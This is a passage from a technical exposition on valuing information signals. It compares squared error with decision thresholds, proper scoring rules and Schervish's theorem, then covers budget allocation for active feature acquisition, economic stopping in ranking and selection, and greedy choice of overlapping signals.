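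The posterior probability has a variance of 0.04 with the credit report and about 0.014 with the guarantor check, so the report removes almost three times as much squared error. But the report never brings p above 0.8, so the bank refuses the applicant whatever the result, and the report's value is zero. The guarantor check leads to a loan one time in ten, and each of those loans has an expected gain of 0.05, so the check is worth 0.005.

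Other lenders may have different thresholds. If lending pays p − t, the same two signals have these values:

| Threshold t | Value of the credit report | Value of the guarantor check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The credit report is worth more up to a threshold of about 0.66, and the guarantor check is worth more from there to 0.85.

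Squared error can also undervalue a signal. Suppose another applicant is exactly at the bank's threshold, with p = 0.8, and a signal would move p up or down by 0.01. The variance is only 0.0001, but the signal is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The guarantor check was worth the same amount for the first applicant, though its variance was more than a hundred times larger.

### Averaging over thresholds

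Now suppose the bank must buy the signal before it knows its threshold, perhaps because interest rates may change. It will learn t before deciding on the loan. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the applicant, then a bank with posterior probability p can expect

∫₀ᵖ (p − t) dt = p²/2

because it lends only when t is below p. The value of a signal is the average of p²/2 with the signal minus its value at the original probability, which is exactly Var(p)/2. The credit report is worth 0.02 to this bank and the guarantor check about 0.007. These are also the areas under the two value curves that the table samples.

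A signal's value depends on the range of thresholds. If t is uniform between 0.75 and 0.85, the credit report is again worth nothing and the guarantor check is worth 0.005 on average.

The outcome can also be a quantity Y rather than a yes-or-no event. If acting yields Y − t, and t is uniform over an interval of length L that contains every possible value of the posterior mean M, the signal's average value is Var(M)/(2L). For the manager's 80% test, the variance of M was 1,894. If her required return were uniform between −50 and 100, the test would be worth 1,894/300, or about 6.3, on average, compared with 16 when her required return was zero.

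### Proper scoring rules and Schervish's theorem

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p minimises the expected penalty by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

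The best-known example is the Brier score, which is squared error with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is strictly proper because the posterior mean, here p itself, is the best forecast under squared error. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster who believes p = 0.7 and reports q has an expected absolute error of 0.7 − 0.4q, and so does best by reporting q = 1.

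*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example. One ball will be drawn at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total absolute error of 1, while a person who gives each colour one third has a total of 4/3, so the absurd forecast gets the better score.

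Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that proper scores for yes-or-no events are mixtures of the losses from yes-or-no decisions. Levinstein introduces the theorem with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means a loss of 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while leaving it means a loss of 4 if it rains and none if it stays dry. A loss of 1 is unavoidable when it rains, so getting wet adds a loss of 3, and carrying the umbrella needlessly adds a loss of 2. Dividing each added loss by their sum, 5, gives 3/5 and 2/5. The person should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 2/5.

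Any such decision comes down to a threshold t, a loss of 1 − t for failing to act when the event happens, and a loss of t for acting when it does not. The sum that was divided out, 5 here, measures the stakes. Let m(t) be the likelihood of facing a decision with threshold t multiplied by its expected stakes. Someone who acts on the forecast q then has an expected loss of

∫_q¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt if the event happens, and ∫₀^q t m(t) dt if it does not.

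Schervish showed that these two penalties always form a proper score, and that every sufficiently regular proper score has this form for some weights m. The score is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere. Pruss (2026) gives an integral representation that needs no continuity assumptions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends Schervish's result from probabilities to estimates of any random variable.

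With m(t) = 2 at every threshold, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score. With m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the logarithmic score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists the same two sets of weights. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of 2 from the Brier result, but this omission does not affect any ranking.

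The theorem also applies to signals. If a buyer updates correctly, the expected fall in a proper score equals the weighted sum of the signal's values at each decision threshold, with weights set by the score. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much each decision counts.

Levinstein shows that the choice of scoring rule can change which source is worth more. A baseball fan thinks her team has an even chance of winning tonight. Looking up the pitcher would move that to 0.75 or 0.25. Another source has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise provides no useful information. The expected Brier score is 0.1875 with the pitcher and 0.2 with the other source, and lower is better, so the pitcher is the better choice. The expected logarithmic scores are about 0.56 and 0.55, which favors the other source. Knowing the pitcher is worth more for an even-odds bet, but only the other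 source can change a decision with a threshold of 0.9.

### Variance, entropy and the decisions behind them

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if, for some decision problem, it equals the expected payoff lost by not knowing the truth, which is the EVPI. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it is zero under certainty and concave, which means that information never raises it on average.

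Variance qualifies, and the decision behind it is estimating a number under squared error. Entropy also qualifies. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the expected logarithmic score of someone who reports p correctly. One decision behind it is therefore choosing a forecast under that score. Frankel and Kamenica mention another, which is choosing a code that minimizes the average message length.

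For yes-or-no events, they show that every decision problem has the same value of information as some collection of weighted threshold decisions. One of their examples has three actions, with the best action changing at probabilities of 8/17 and 4/7. It is equivalent to two threshold decisions at those points, with weights of 17/12 and 7/12. Weighting all thresholds equally gives variance, up to a constant factor, and weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives entropy. The entropy weights grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite, so no probability distribution over thresholds can produce them.

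Switching from squared error to entropy does not by itself solve the problem for a buyer with a threshold decision. For the bank's first applicant, the credit report lowers entropy by 0.082 and the guarantor check lowers it by 0.030, so entropy also ranks the credit report first, even though it is worthless for the bank's decision. Both signals are useless at the extreme thresholds that entropy weights most heavily.

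Each valid measure of uncertainty has a matching measure of how much a piece of news was worth. For variance, the matching measure is the squared change in the mean, and for entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. The average of the matching measure always equals the expected fall in uncertainty, but this equality need not hold for a mismatched pair, such as entropy and squared distance.

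This matters if the buyer pays a seller according to how far the news moves a probability. Starting from 0.5, revealing the outcome at once moves the probability by 0.5. If the seller instead sells a 70% accurate test first and the outcome later, the probability moves by 0.2 and then by an average of 0.42, for a total of 0.62. The seller earns more for the same information by splitting it. With squared distance, the expected total is 0.25 either way. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among rules whose payments are never negative and are zero when there is no news, the valid measures are the only ones that never reward delay.

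Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, found a gap in the theorem about valid measures. They construct a measure for three possible outcomes that is concave and zero under certainty but does not come from any decision problem with a best action. This is because the decision-maker can get ever closer to the least upper bound of the payoffs but cannot reach it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* handles this by using that bound instead of requiring a best action.

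Its main theorem shows that every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added. Squared error is not equivalent to the bank's loan decision plus a separate decision, whatever the conversion rate. At the threshold, a signal that moves p up or down by d is worth d/2 to the bank but gives p a variance of only d². At any fixed rate, the bank's gain is larger than the converted variance when d is small enough.

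### Signals that every payoff ranks the same way

Sometimes the payoff does not affect which signal is better. Signal B is a garbled version of signal A if someone could produce B from A by adding noise unrelated to the outcome. By Blackwell's theorem, A is worth at least as much as B for every payoff and every prior probability if and only if B is a garbled version of A.

Levinstein compares two forecasters, Carol and Bob, whose probabilities Alice would adopt. Carol will say 0.8 or 0.2 and Bob will say 0.6 or 0.4, so every strictly proper score favours Carol in expectation. Blackwell's theorem explains this, because Alice could imitate Bob by reversing Carol's answer a third of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6).

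The same reasoning applies to any set of signals that contains another, since a buyer can ignore the extra ones. If the buyer updates correctly, squared error and every other payoff rank the larger set at least as high as the smaller one, before prices are subtracted. But in most pairs of signals, neither contains the other. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, describe Blackwell's ordering as lower expected loss under every loss function, and stress that it leaves many pairs unranked. The credit report and the guarantor check are one such unranked pair, since which of them is worth more changes at a threshold of about 0.66.

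If a single outcome and the signals about it are jointly normal, the signal that leaves less variance in the outcome is better for every payoff, but how much better depends on the payoff. For example, suppose both signals are normal in Y = 3Z1 + Z2 from group A, and an action pays Y − 3. Buying Z1 gives a forecast with a standard deviation of 3, which exceeds 3 by 0.25 on average, counting shortfalls as zero. Buying Z2 gives a forecast with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0.0004. Z1 therefore removes nine times as much variance as Z2 but is worth about 650 times as much. If Z2 costs a ninth as much as Z1, the two reduce variance equally per euro, but their payoffs per euro are very different.

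### Payoffs that depend on what others do

A firm setting a price may care about both demand and its competitors' prices. Hellwig and colleagues study a game in which each player wants to choose an action close to a target, rA + (1 − r)s, where s is the unknown state, A is the average action of the other players and r < 1 is the weight on that average. Each player's payoff is minus the squared distance between its action and the target, minus the cost c of information.

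The payoff is quadratic, so the best action is still a posterior mean, but it is the mean of the target. The expected payoff, given the player's information, is

−[ (1 − r)² Var(s) + r² Var(A) + 2r(1 − r) Cov(A, s) ] − c

Hellwig and colleagues' printed equation omits the minus sign before the bracket. The variance of the state is only one of three terms, so the most informative signal about the state may not be the best one to buy.

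Suppose r = 1/2 and the state has variance 1. A firm can buy either a public bulletin, which reports the state with independent noise of variance 1, or a private study, whose noise has variance 1/2. Everyone else reads the bulletin and, in equilibrium, sets their action to half its figure.

| Purchase | Variance left in the state | Variance left in others' average action | Expected squared distance from the target |
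|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Private study | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The private study estimates the state more accurately than the bulletin does, but it leaves twice the loss. Each of the three terms in the loss contributes 1/12 after the study, while only the state term remains after the bulletin. The study would have to reduce the variance of the state to 1/9 to match the bulletin's loss.

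A signal's value also depends on how many others buy it. If the firm can learn the state exactly and nobody else does, learning it is worth (1 − r)² times its variance, or 0.25 here. If everyone else learns it, their actions follow the state and the value rises to 1. At a price of 0.5, everyone buying and nobody buying are both equilibria. Hellwig and colleagues also show that a more precise signal can lower a player's expected payoff. This can happen when players' signals share some noise, because a signal that is more precise about the state can reveal less about that noise, and so less about what the others will do.

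### Squared error as a default

A statistical office that publishes forecasts for thousands of users cannot compute the value of a signal for each of them. Squared error can be computed without knowing their payoffs, and it gives every threshold equal weight, which is why Levinstein calls the Brier score the most egalitarian scoring rule.

It also limits how much value a buyer can miss. If acting pays Y − t, a signal is worth most when t equals the current mean, and its value there is half the average absolute change in the forecast. The average absolute change is never more than the standard deviation. So at any threshold,

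value of the signal ≤ ½ √Var(M)

A signal that barely changes the forecast therefore cannot be worth much to any user with this kind of payoff. The credit report can be worth at most 0.1 to such a user, and the guarantor check at most 0.058. A signal can still change the forecast and be worth nothing, as the credit report's value of zero shows.

Weighting all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does, still assumes something about what users will do. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner needs different insurance if the probability of a house fire is 0.01 than if it is 0.0001, so small thresholds should get more weight than the Brier score gives them. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million changes no decision, so the logarithmic score gives the very smallest thresholds too much weight.

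*U-Calibration* (2023) proves a more general limitation for forecasts made in sequence. Optimising them for one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret (the shortfall against a benchmark chosen with hindsight) for every possible user. Well-calibrated forecasts, for which events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, can guarantee this, but calibration takes longer to achieve than good performance on a single score.

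Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue for scoring tests by the decisions they inform. In their example, 20% of cancer patients have disease in nearby lymph nodes, and missing it is 19 times as bad as operating unnecessarily. Surgeons should therefore operate when the probability of nodal disease is above 5%. One test detects 50% of cases and correctly clears 95% of patients without nodal disease, and the other detects 95% and clears 50%. With calibrated probabilities, the first has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139.

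Assel and colleagues compare the tests by net benefit, the share of patients correctly treated minus 1/19 of the share treated needlessly. If surgeons operate only after a positive result, net benefit is 0.098 for the first test and 0.169 for the second. Operating on everyone scores 0.158, so following the first test is worse than not testing. A surgeon who updates correctly would avoid that loss, because a negative result on the first test still leaves a probability of about 12%, which is high enough to operate. The first test is then worth nothing and the second is worth 0.011, the same kind of reversal as with the bank.

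Flores and colleagues reply that this is an argument against averaging over every threshold, and that a proper score can be restricted to the plausible ones. For this kind of decision, they suggest an interval such as 5% to 20%. The second test is better at every threshold in that interval except 20%, where the two tie, so the restricted score ranks them correctly without anyone having to choose 5% in particular.

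Fewer than 15% of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences used proper scores such as the Brier score, according to a review carried out with a language model. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. It corresponds to a single threshold of one half, where false positives and false negatives are equally bad. That is a much stronger assumption about the user than equal weights on all thresholds.

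A buyer who knows the payoffs should therefore compute a signal's value directly, and one who knows only a range of payoffs should average the value over that range. The answer can depend heavily on the range. If the bank's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the credit report is worth 0.0125 and the guarantor check 0.015, so a small difference in price would determine which to buy. If the range starts at 0.55 instead, the credit report is worth more.

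## Spending a fixed budget across many cases

A hospital that sees thousands of patients a year usually has one budget for all their tests, so money spent on one patient's scan can't be spent on another patient. The best way to divide the budget depends on exactly what it limits.

### Per-case budgets, average budgets and prices

Let S(x) be the set of signals that a rule buys when the cheap signals are x, and let c(S) be the price of that set. With a per-case budget of B, the buyer's problem is to

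minimise E( Q(S(X), X) ) subject to c(S(x)) ≤ B for every x.

With an average budget, only mean spending has to stay within the limit:

minimise E( Q(S(X), X) ) subject to E( c(S(X)) ) ≤ B.

The buyer can also drop the limit and charge a price against accuracy:

minimise E( Q(S(X), X) + λ c(S(X)) ).

Here λ is an exchange rate between squared error and money. A test that costs 3 is worth buying only if it lowers the expected squared error by more than 3λ.

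Machine-learning papers usually call the per-case limit a hard budget and the price a soft budget. *AFABench* describes a per-case limit as easier to interpret, but some cases need more than B for an accurate prediction. A price lets spending vary with the case, but few people have an intuition for what λ should be. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) combines a price and a per-case limit in one objective, but its experiments, like most earlier work, use only one at a time.

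A fixed annual sum is close to an average budget if there are many cases, but actual spending will vary around the average. A rule that buys a signal costing 1 in half of all cases will spend an average of 500 on 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of about 16. A buyer who cannot overspend therefore needs a small reserve.

### The threshold rule

Suppose there is only one signal on offer. Write g(x) for the expected fall in squared error from buying it, c(x) for its price, and s(x) for the probability that the rule buys it. With an average budget, the buyer wants to maximise E( s(X) g(X) ) while keeping E( s(X) c(X) ) at or below B. Charging λ for each unit spent turns this into maximising

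E( s(X) [ g(X) − λ c(X) ] ) + λB

The last term is the same for every rule, and the first splits into a separate decision for each x. The buyer should buy when the bracket is positive, which means when

g(x) / c(x) > λ

A higher λ reduces spending, so the buyer raises λ until mean spending equals B. This value of λ is the budget multiplier. If the buyer can afford every purchase with a positive gain, the multiplier is zero and the buyer should leave any remaining money unspent.

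To see that no other rule does better, let r be any rule that keeps to the budget. The threshold rule does at least as well as r on the bracket at every x, so

E( s g ) − E( r g ) ≥ λ ( E( s c ) − E( r c ) ) ≥ 0

The last step holds because the threshold rule spends all of B and r spends at most B. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero anyway.

The rule ranks cases by gain per unit of cost, so the case with the largest gain does not always come first. A case with a gain of 12 at a cost of 3 has a ratio of 4, so it ranks below a case with a gain of 5 at a cost of 1, which has a ratio of 5.

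### Equal prices and the question of when to ask a person

If the signal costs 1 in every case, B is the share of cases the budget covers, and the buyer should choose the cases with the largest gains. The multiplier is then the (1 − B) quantile of the gains, which is the gain that a share B of cases exceed. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the budget covers 20% of cases, the multiplier is 8. The average gain in the chosen cases is 9, so the purchases lower the average error by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Extending the budget to 21% of cases would lower it by about another 0.08, or 8 per unit of extra budget.

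Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, derive this rule for a model that can ask a human expert for input, such as a physician's opinion on a chest X-ray. One predictor uses only the data the model already has, and another also uses the expert's answer. The model may ask in at most a share β of cases. It should ask when the expected reduction in loss from the answer exceeds the (1 − β) quantile of that expected reduction across cases. The theorem takes both predictors as given and holds for any loss, not only squared error. The threshold is never below zero, so the model never asks when the answer is expected to make the prediction worse.

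In practice, the expected reductions have to be estimated, and Pugnana and colleagues set the threshold on a separate tenth of their data. They also found that penalizing each query to the expert during training can help even when the real constraint is a budget. One of their methods relied too heavily on the expert, so the predictor it used without the expert's input was poor. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per query during training raised the method's accuracy on X-rays by about 16% when it could query the expert in only one case in ten.

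The proof assumes that the gains vary continuously, so that no sizeable group of cases has a gain exactly at the threshold. This assumption fails when there are only a few kinds of case.

### Two kinds of case and half a unit of money

Suppose half of all cases are high-gain and half are low-gain. A signal that costs 1 lowers the expected error by 8 in high-gain cases and by 2 in low-gain cases, and the budget averages 0.5 per case. Buying the signal for every high-gain case uses the whole budget and cuts the average error by 0.5 × 8 = 4. Buying it for a random half of all cases costs the same but cuts the average error by only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Under a limit of 0.5 on each case, the signal could never be bought, because it costs 1.

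| Budget | Fall in average error, targeted buying | Fall in average error, random buying | Fall in average error, per-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a budget of 0.5, any multiplier λ between 2 and 8 leads to the same purchases. Raising the budget would gain only 2 per unit, while cutting it would lose 8 per unit. With λ = 5, the buyer could misjudge either gain by almost 3 without changing any purchase.

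No price λ leads to spending of 0.75 by itself. The buyer spends nothing if λ is above 8, 0.5 if it is between 2 and 8, and 1 if it is below 2. To spend 0.75, the buyer has to set λ at exactly 2, where buying and not buying are equally good in low-gain cases, and then buy a scan in half of those cases. The buyer can pick that half at random or in any other way, such as taking every second patient.

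### Why an average budget does at least as well

A rule that limits spending on each case also satisfies an average budget equal to its average spending. The best rule for that average budget therefore cannot have a higher error than the per-case rule.

Aronsson and Chehreghani prove the corresponding result for a price. Let L be a rule's expected loss and C its mean spending. The rule that is best at price λ has a total no higher than that of the best per-case rule:

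L(price) + λ C(price) ≤ L(per-case) + λ C(per-case)

If the two rules spend the same on average, the cost terms cancel and L(price) ≤ L(per-case). Setting the price so that average spending matches may require randomising, as in the example. The result applies only to optimal rules, and a trained rule may be far from optimal.

The advantage was still large in their experiments. All eight methods scored higher on average across 12 datasets with a price than with a per-case limit. On one synthetic dataset, their own method with a price reached 94.5% accuracy at an average cost of 4.61. With per-case limits of 4 and 5, it reached 75.9% and 86.5%, and it needed a limit of 7 to reach 94.9%.

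A study that tests one method with a price and another with a per-case limit can therefore get their ranking backwards. Two of the eight methods, GSMRL and OL, use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. GSMRL had a higher average score than OL both with a price (0.756 against 0.707) and with per-case limits (0.671 against 0.595). But OL with a price scored higher than GSMRL with per-case limits (0.707 against 0.671). According to *AFABench*, nearly all earlier studies break at least one condition for a fair comparison, most often by mixing the two kinds of budget. In its own tests, planning several purchases ahead helped less under per-case limits, probably because those limits leave less room to spend more on difficult cases.

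A per-case limit is still the right model when the resource cannot move between cases. For example, a doctor can safely draw only a limited amount of blood from each newborn, and drawing less from one doesn't make it safe to draw more from another.

### Information gain minus a multiple of cost

When several signals are available, a common method buys them one at a time. It scores each remaining signal by its expected information gain (the expected fall in the entropy of the outcome) minus λ times its price. It then buys the highest-scoring signal that the per-case budget still allows, and stops when no score is positive. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, works out what this rule optimises and how far it can fall short.

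The analysis depends on the gains adding up. On average, the expected gains from the purchases sum to the information about the outcome in the buyer's complete record of purchases and results. For example, let X1 and X2 be fair coins that show 0 or 1, and let Y equal X2 if X1 is 0, and 0 otherwise. The buyer buys X1 first and buys X2 only if X1 is 0. The first purchase is worth 0.311 bits. The second is worth a full bit but is made only half the time, so the total is 0.811 bits, which is all the initial uncertainty about Y. Computing the value of each set over all cases and averaging over the sets bought gives only 0.561 bits, because this ignores that the buyer pays for X2 only when it is useful.

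If V is the total information and C is the mean spending, each purchase is the single step that most increases V − λC, the objective with a price. So λ is the multiplier for an average budget, although the rule also limits spending on each case. However, the best single step may not be part of the best plan.

Bingham bounds the shortfall in two parts. Let V* be the most information that any rule can gain with a per-case budget of B, and let L be the highest attainable value of V − λC. The best per-case rule spends at most B, so V* ≤ L + λB. If the rule in use falls short of L by Δ, then L = V − λC + Δ, and substituting this gives

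V* − V ≤ λ(B − C) + Δ

The first term is the charge on unspent money, and the second is the loss from looking only one step ahead. The argument requires only that the best rule spend no more than B on average, so the same bound covers the best rule for an average budget. It also works for squared error. In the example with two kinds of case, a buyer who sets λ = 9 buys nothing, which is the right choice at that price. Δ is therefore zero and the bound is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, while the true shortfall is 4. At λ = 5 both terms are zero, so the rule is optimal.

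For rules that choose a set of signals in advance, Bingham also bounds how much information is lost by limiting spending on each case instead of average spending. If the information in each set is plotted against its price, the best points attainable with an average budget form the upper edge of the plot, because a buyer can randomise between two sets to reach any point on the line between them. If the budget B lies between two corners of this edge with prices c1 and c2, and λ is the slope between them, the loss is at most λ(c2 − c1). For example, suppose the only signal costs 2 and provides 6 units of information, and B is 1. A buyer with a per-case limit can't buy the signal, while a buyer with an average budget can buy it in half the cases and gain an average of 3 units per case. The loss is therefore 3, and the bound is 3 × 2 = 6. The printed bound does not vanish when B equals the price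 of an available set, although Bingham writes that it does. A step in the proof gives a tighter bound, λ(B − c1), which equals 3 in this example and vanishes when B equals c1.

To test how tight the two-part bound is, Bingham solved 4,000 small problems exactly, each with three to six signals at unequal prices. The proved bound held in every problem. The one-step loss Δ averaged 0.006 nats (units of entropy using natural logarithms), so most of the slack in the bound came from unspent money. When the rule had spent nearly its whole budget, the bound averaged 0.089 nats and the true shortfall averaged 0.006. In a related set of 600 problems, Δ was zero 97.3% of the time. Scoring signals by gain divided by cost, with the same stopping rule, led to the same purchases in all 600.

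These findings are less reassuring about rules that adapt to each signal's result. The theorem defines L over all such rules, but Bingham computes it by listing fixed sets of signals. An adaptive rule may do better than any fixed set, which would make the true Δ larger than the measured one.

The bound cannot be calculated for the large clinical problem in the same paper. With 30 groups of tests, there are more than a billion possible sets and far more adaptive rules, so Bingham cannot compute L, and Δ is unknown. If all prices are equal, another bound on Δ needs no search. It is a fraction of all the information in the signals, and the fraction depends on how strongly the signals complement each other. By the paper's own formula, this fraction never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, although the paper describes the bound as vanishing in the best case.

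The gains are also estimates from trained models. Bingham shows that the rule makes the same purchases as it would with the true gains if each estimate is within ε of the truth and the best action, including stopping, always beats the alternatives by more than 2ε. The guarantee does not cover decisions with a smaller margin.

### Rules that end up buying nothing

The gain-minus-cost rule buys nothing when no signal's expected gain exceeds λ times its price. This is sometimes correct, as with λ = 9 above, but the rule can also buy nothing when buying would be worthwhile.

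Rare outcomes are one cause. No signal can reduce entropy by more than its starting value, which is only 0.056 nats for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. Bingham's experiments mostly use λ = 0.005 nats per dollar. At that rate, even a test that is never wrong cannot have a positive score if it costs more than $11.20. Missing the disease may cost far more than that, but entropy doesn't measure this cost.

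Signals that are useful only together are another cause. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. The two coins together determine the outcome, but one alone gives no information about it. Each coin therefore has a gain of zero and a negative score, so the rule buys neither, however cheap they are.

A per-case budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits spending without requiring any. On hospital records, seven of the nine published methods that Bingham compared with the rule stopped early in at least about seven in eight cases, usually after buying little or nothing. Low starting entropy cannot be the reason there, since it was 2.85 nats, close to the maximum of 3.04 for 21 conditions. The individual tests may have been weak, but Bingham did not check the scores these methods gave them.

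A buyer can set λ by adjusting it on past cases until mean spending matches the budget. This is safer than borrowing a value from another problem, which could be badly wrong. On a sample of the same records, for example, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.05 cut Bingham's average spending from about $20 to nothing. A rule that still buys nothing at low prices suggests poor estimates or signals that are useful only in combination.

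### Spending until the next observation no longer pays

A preset budget may not be the right size. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) discusses three approaches to paying for observations when choosing the best of several options, such as treatments in a clinical trial. The first fixes the budget and minimises the expected loss from a wrong choice. The second fixes the precision and minimises the amount of sampling needed to keep the risk of a wrong choice below a chosen level. The third, called the economics of selection, minimises the cost of sampling plus the expected loss, so the amount of sampling depends on the stakes.

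In their example, a new option has an unknown value and the alternative is worth exactly 0. Before sampling, the decision-maker's beliefs about the new option follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 44,700. Each observation costs 1 and has an error with a standard deviation of 100,000. Their formula gives these expected costs for samples of a fixed size:

| Observations | Cost of sampling | Expected loss from a wrong choice | Total |
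|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 830 | 880 |
| 207 | 207 | 212 | 419 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44 | 1,044 |

The best fixed sample size is 207. At that point, one more observation would lower the expected loss by about 1, which is the cost of that observation. If observations cost an eighth as much, the best size rises to 594.

A decision-maker who can look at the results as they arrive takes about 119 observations on average, with a total cost of about 189, compared with about 482 for a fixed sample of 119. The improvement comes from spending unevenly, because sampling ends quickly when early results are clear and continues much longer for close calls. The standard deviation of the sample size is 164. A budget that limits average spending across cases has the same advantage over a limit on each case.

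After each observation, the decision-maker compares stopping now with taking one more observation and keeping the option to continue. Considering only the next observation could end sampling too early, because ten noisy results might change a choice that one could not.

Requiring a preset precision can be very expensive by comparison. If the new option is actually worth 2,000, a sample of 207 leads to the wrong choice about 39% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about 6,800 observations, which would cost more than three times the 2,000 at stake. Chick and colleagues calculate that such a guarantee is worth paying for only if each observation costs less than about a thousandth of a unit.

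Economic stopping, like putting a price on squared error, requires a common unit for costs and benefits. Health authorities in England, for example, have a conversion rate between money and years of healthy life. When the budget is preset, the multiplier shows the conversion rate it implies. In the example with two kinds of case, suppose the signal costs €1 and the average budget is €0.50. That budget is right if one unit of squared error is worth between €0.125 and €0.50. If a unit is worth €0.60, the budget is too small, because each extra euro would buy a reduction worth €1.20. If a unit is worth only €0.10, the buyer should spend nothing, because even the high-gain purchases return €0.80 per euro.

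## Choosing a set of signals that overlap or complement each other

A budget multiplier sets how much error a signal must remove per unit of money, but how much it removes depends on which other signals the buyer has bought. Two signals that repeat each other are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, while two that are useful only in combination are worth more. The buyer therefore has to value sets of signals, and 20 signals form more than a million sets.

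### Three signals and money for two

Let Y be normal with mean zero and variance 1, and let N be independent normal noise, also with variance 1. A buyer can afford two of three equally priced signals. Z1 is Y + N, Z2 is N, and Z3 is Y plus separate normal noise with variance 0.9.

| Signals bought | Squared error left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Z1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Z2 | 1 | 0 |
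| Z3 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Z1 and Z3 | 0.321 | 0.679 |
| Z2 and Z3 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Z1 and Z2 | 0 | 1 |

Z1 and Z3 overlap because both are noisy readings of Y. Their separate reductions add up to 1.026, which is more than knowing Y exactly is worth, so a buyer who paid the full separate value of each would overpay.

Z1 and Z2 are complements. Z2 alone carries no information about Y, but subtracting it from Z1 gives Y exactly. A laboratory's reading of a blank sample works the same way, since it shows the instrument's error and nothing about the patient. Statisticians call a variable like Z2 a suppressor.

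A greedy buyer takes Z3 first, because it reduces the error most on its own, and then Z1. Together they leave an error of 0.321, while the best pair, Z1 and Z2, leaves none. The loss from buying greedily can be much larger. If N has variance 100 and the noise in Z3 has variance 90, the greedy buyer still takes Z3 and Z1 and removes about 2% of the variance of Y, while Z1 and Z2 still remove all of it.

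### Diminishing returns and what they guarantee

Write F(S) for the gain from buying the set S, with F(∅) = 0. The function F is submodular if adding a signal j to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one:

F(S ∪ {j}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {j}) − F(T) whenever T contains S but not j.

Submodularity is the law of diminishing returns applied to sets. If F is submodular and never falls as the set grows, a greedy choice of k signals achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the gain from the best k signals. This bound is 75% for two signals and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved it in 1978.

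To prove this, suppose the greedy buyer's set is worth less than the best set by some gap. Adding all k members of the best set to the greedy buyer's set would close the gap. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each member separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one member would add at least 1/k of it. The greedy buyer's next purchase adds at least as much, so every purchase shrinks the gap to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size.

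In the table, the greedy pair achieves 68% of the best reduction in squared error. If the reduction were submodular, the greedy pair would achieve at least 75%, so it cannot be submodular here.

Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, apply the theorem to choosing sensors and point out that it also helps to judge other methods. Where the theorem holds, the best set is worth at most 1.58 times the greedy set, so a buyer who uses another method can calculate how far that method's choice could be from the best.

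### Signals with different prices

If prices differ, choosing by gain alone can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 10, one signal costs 10 and has a gain of 10, and ten others each cost 1 and have a gain of 9. A buyer who takes the largest gain first spends the whole budget on the expensive signal and gets 10, instead of the 90 available from buying the other ten.

Choosing signals by gain per unit of cost can also fail. Suppose the budget is 10, and one signal costs 1 and provides a gain of 2, while another costs 10 and provides a gain of 10. The first has the better ratio, but after buying it, the buyer can no longer afford the second and gets a gain of 2 instead of 10.

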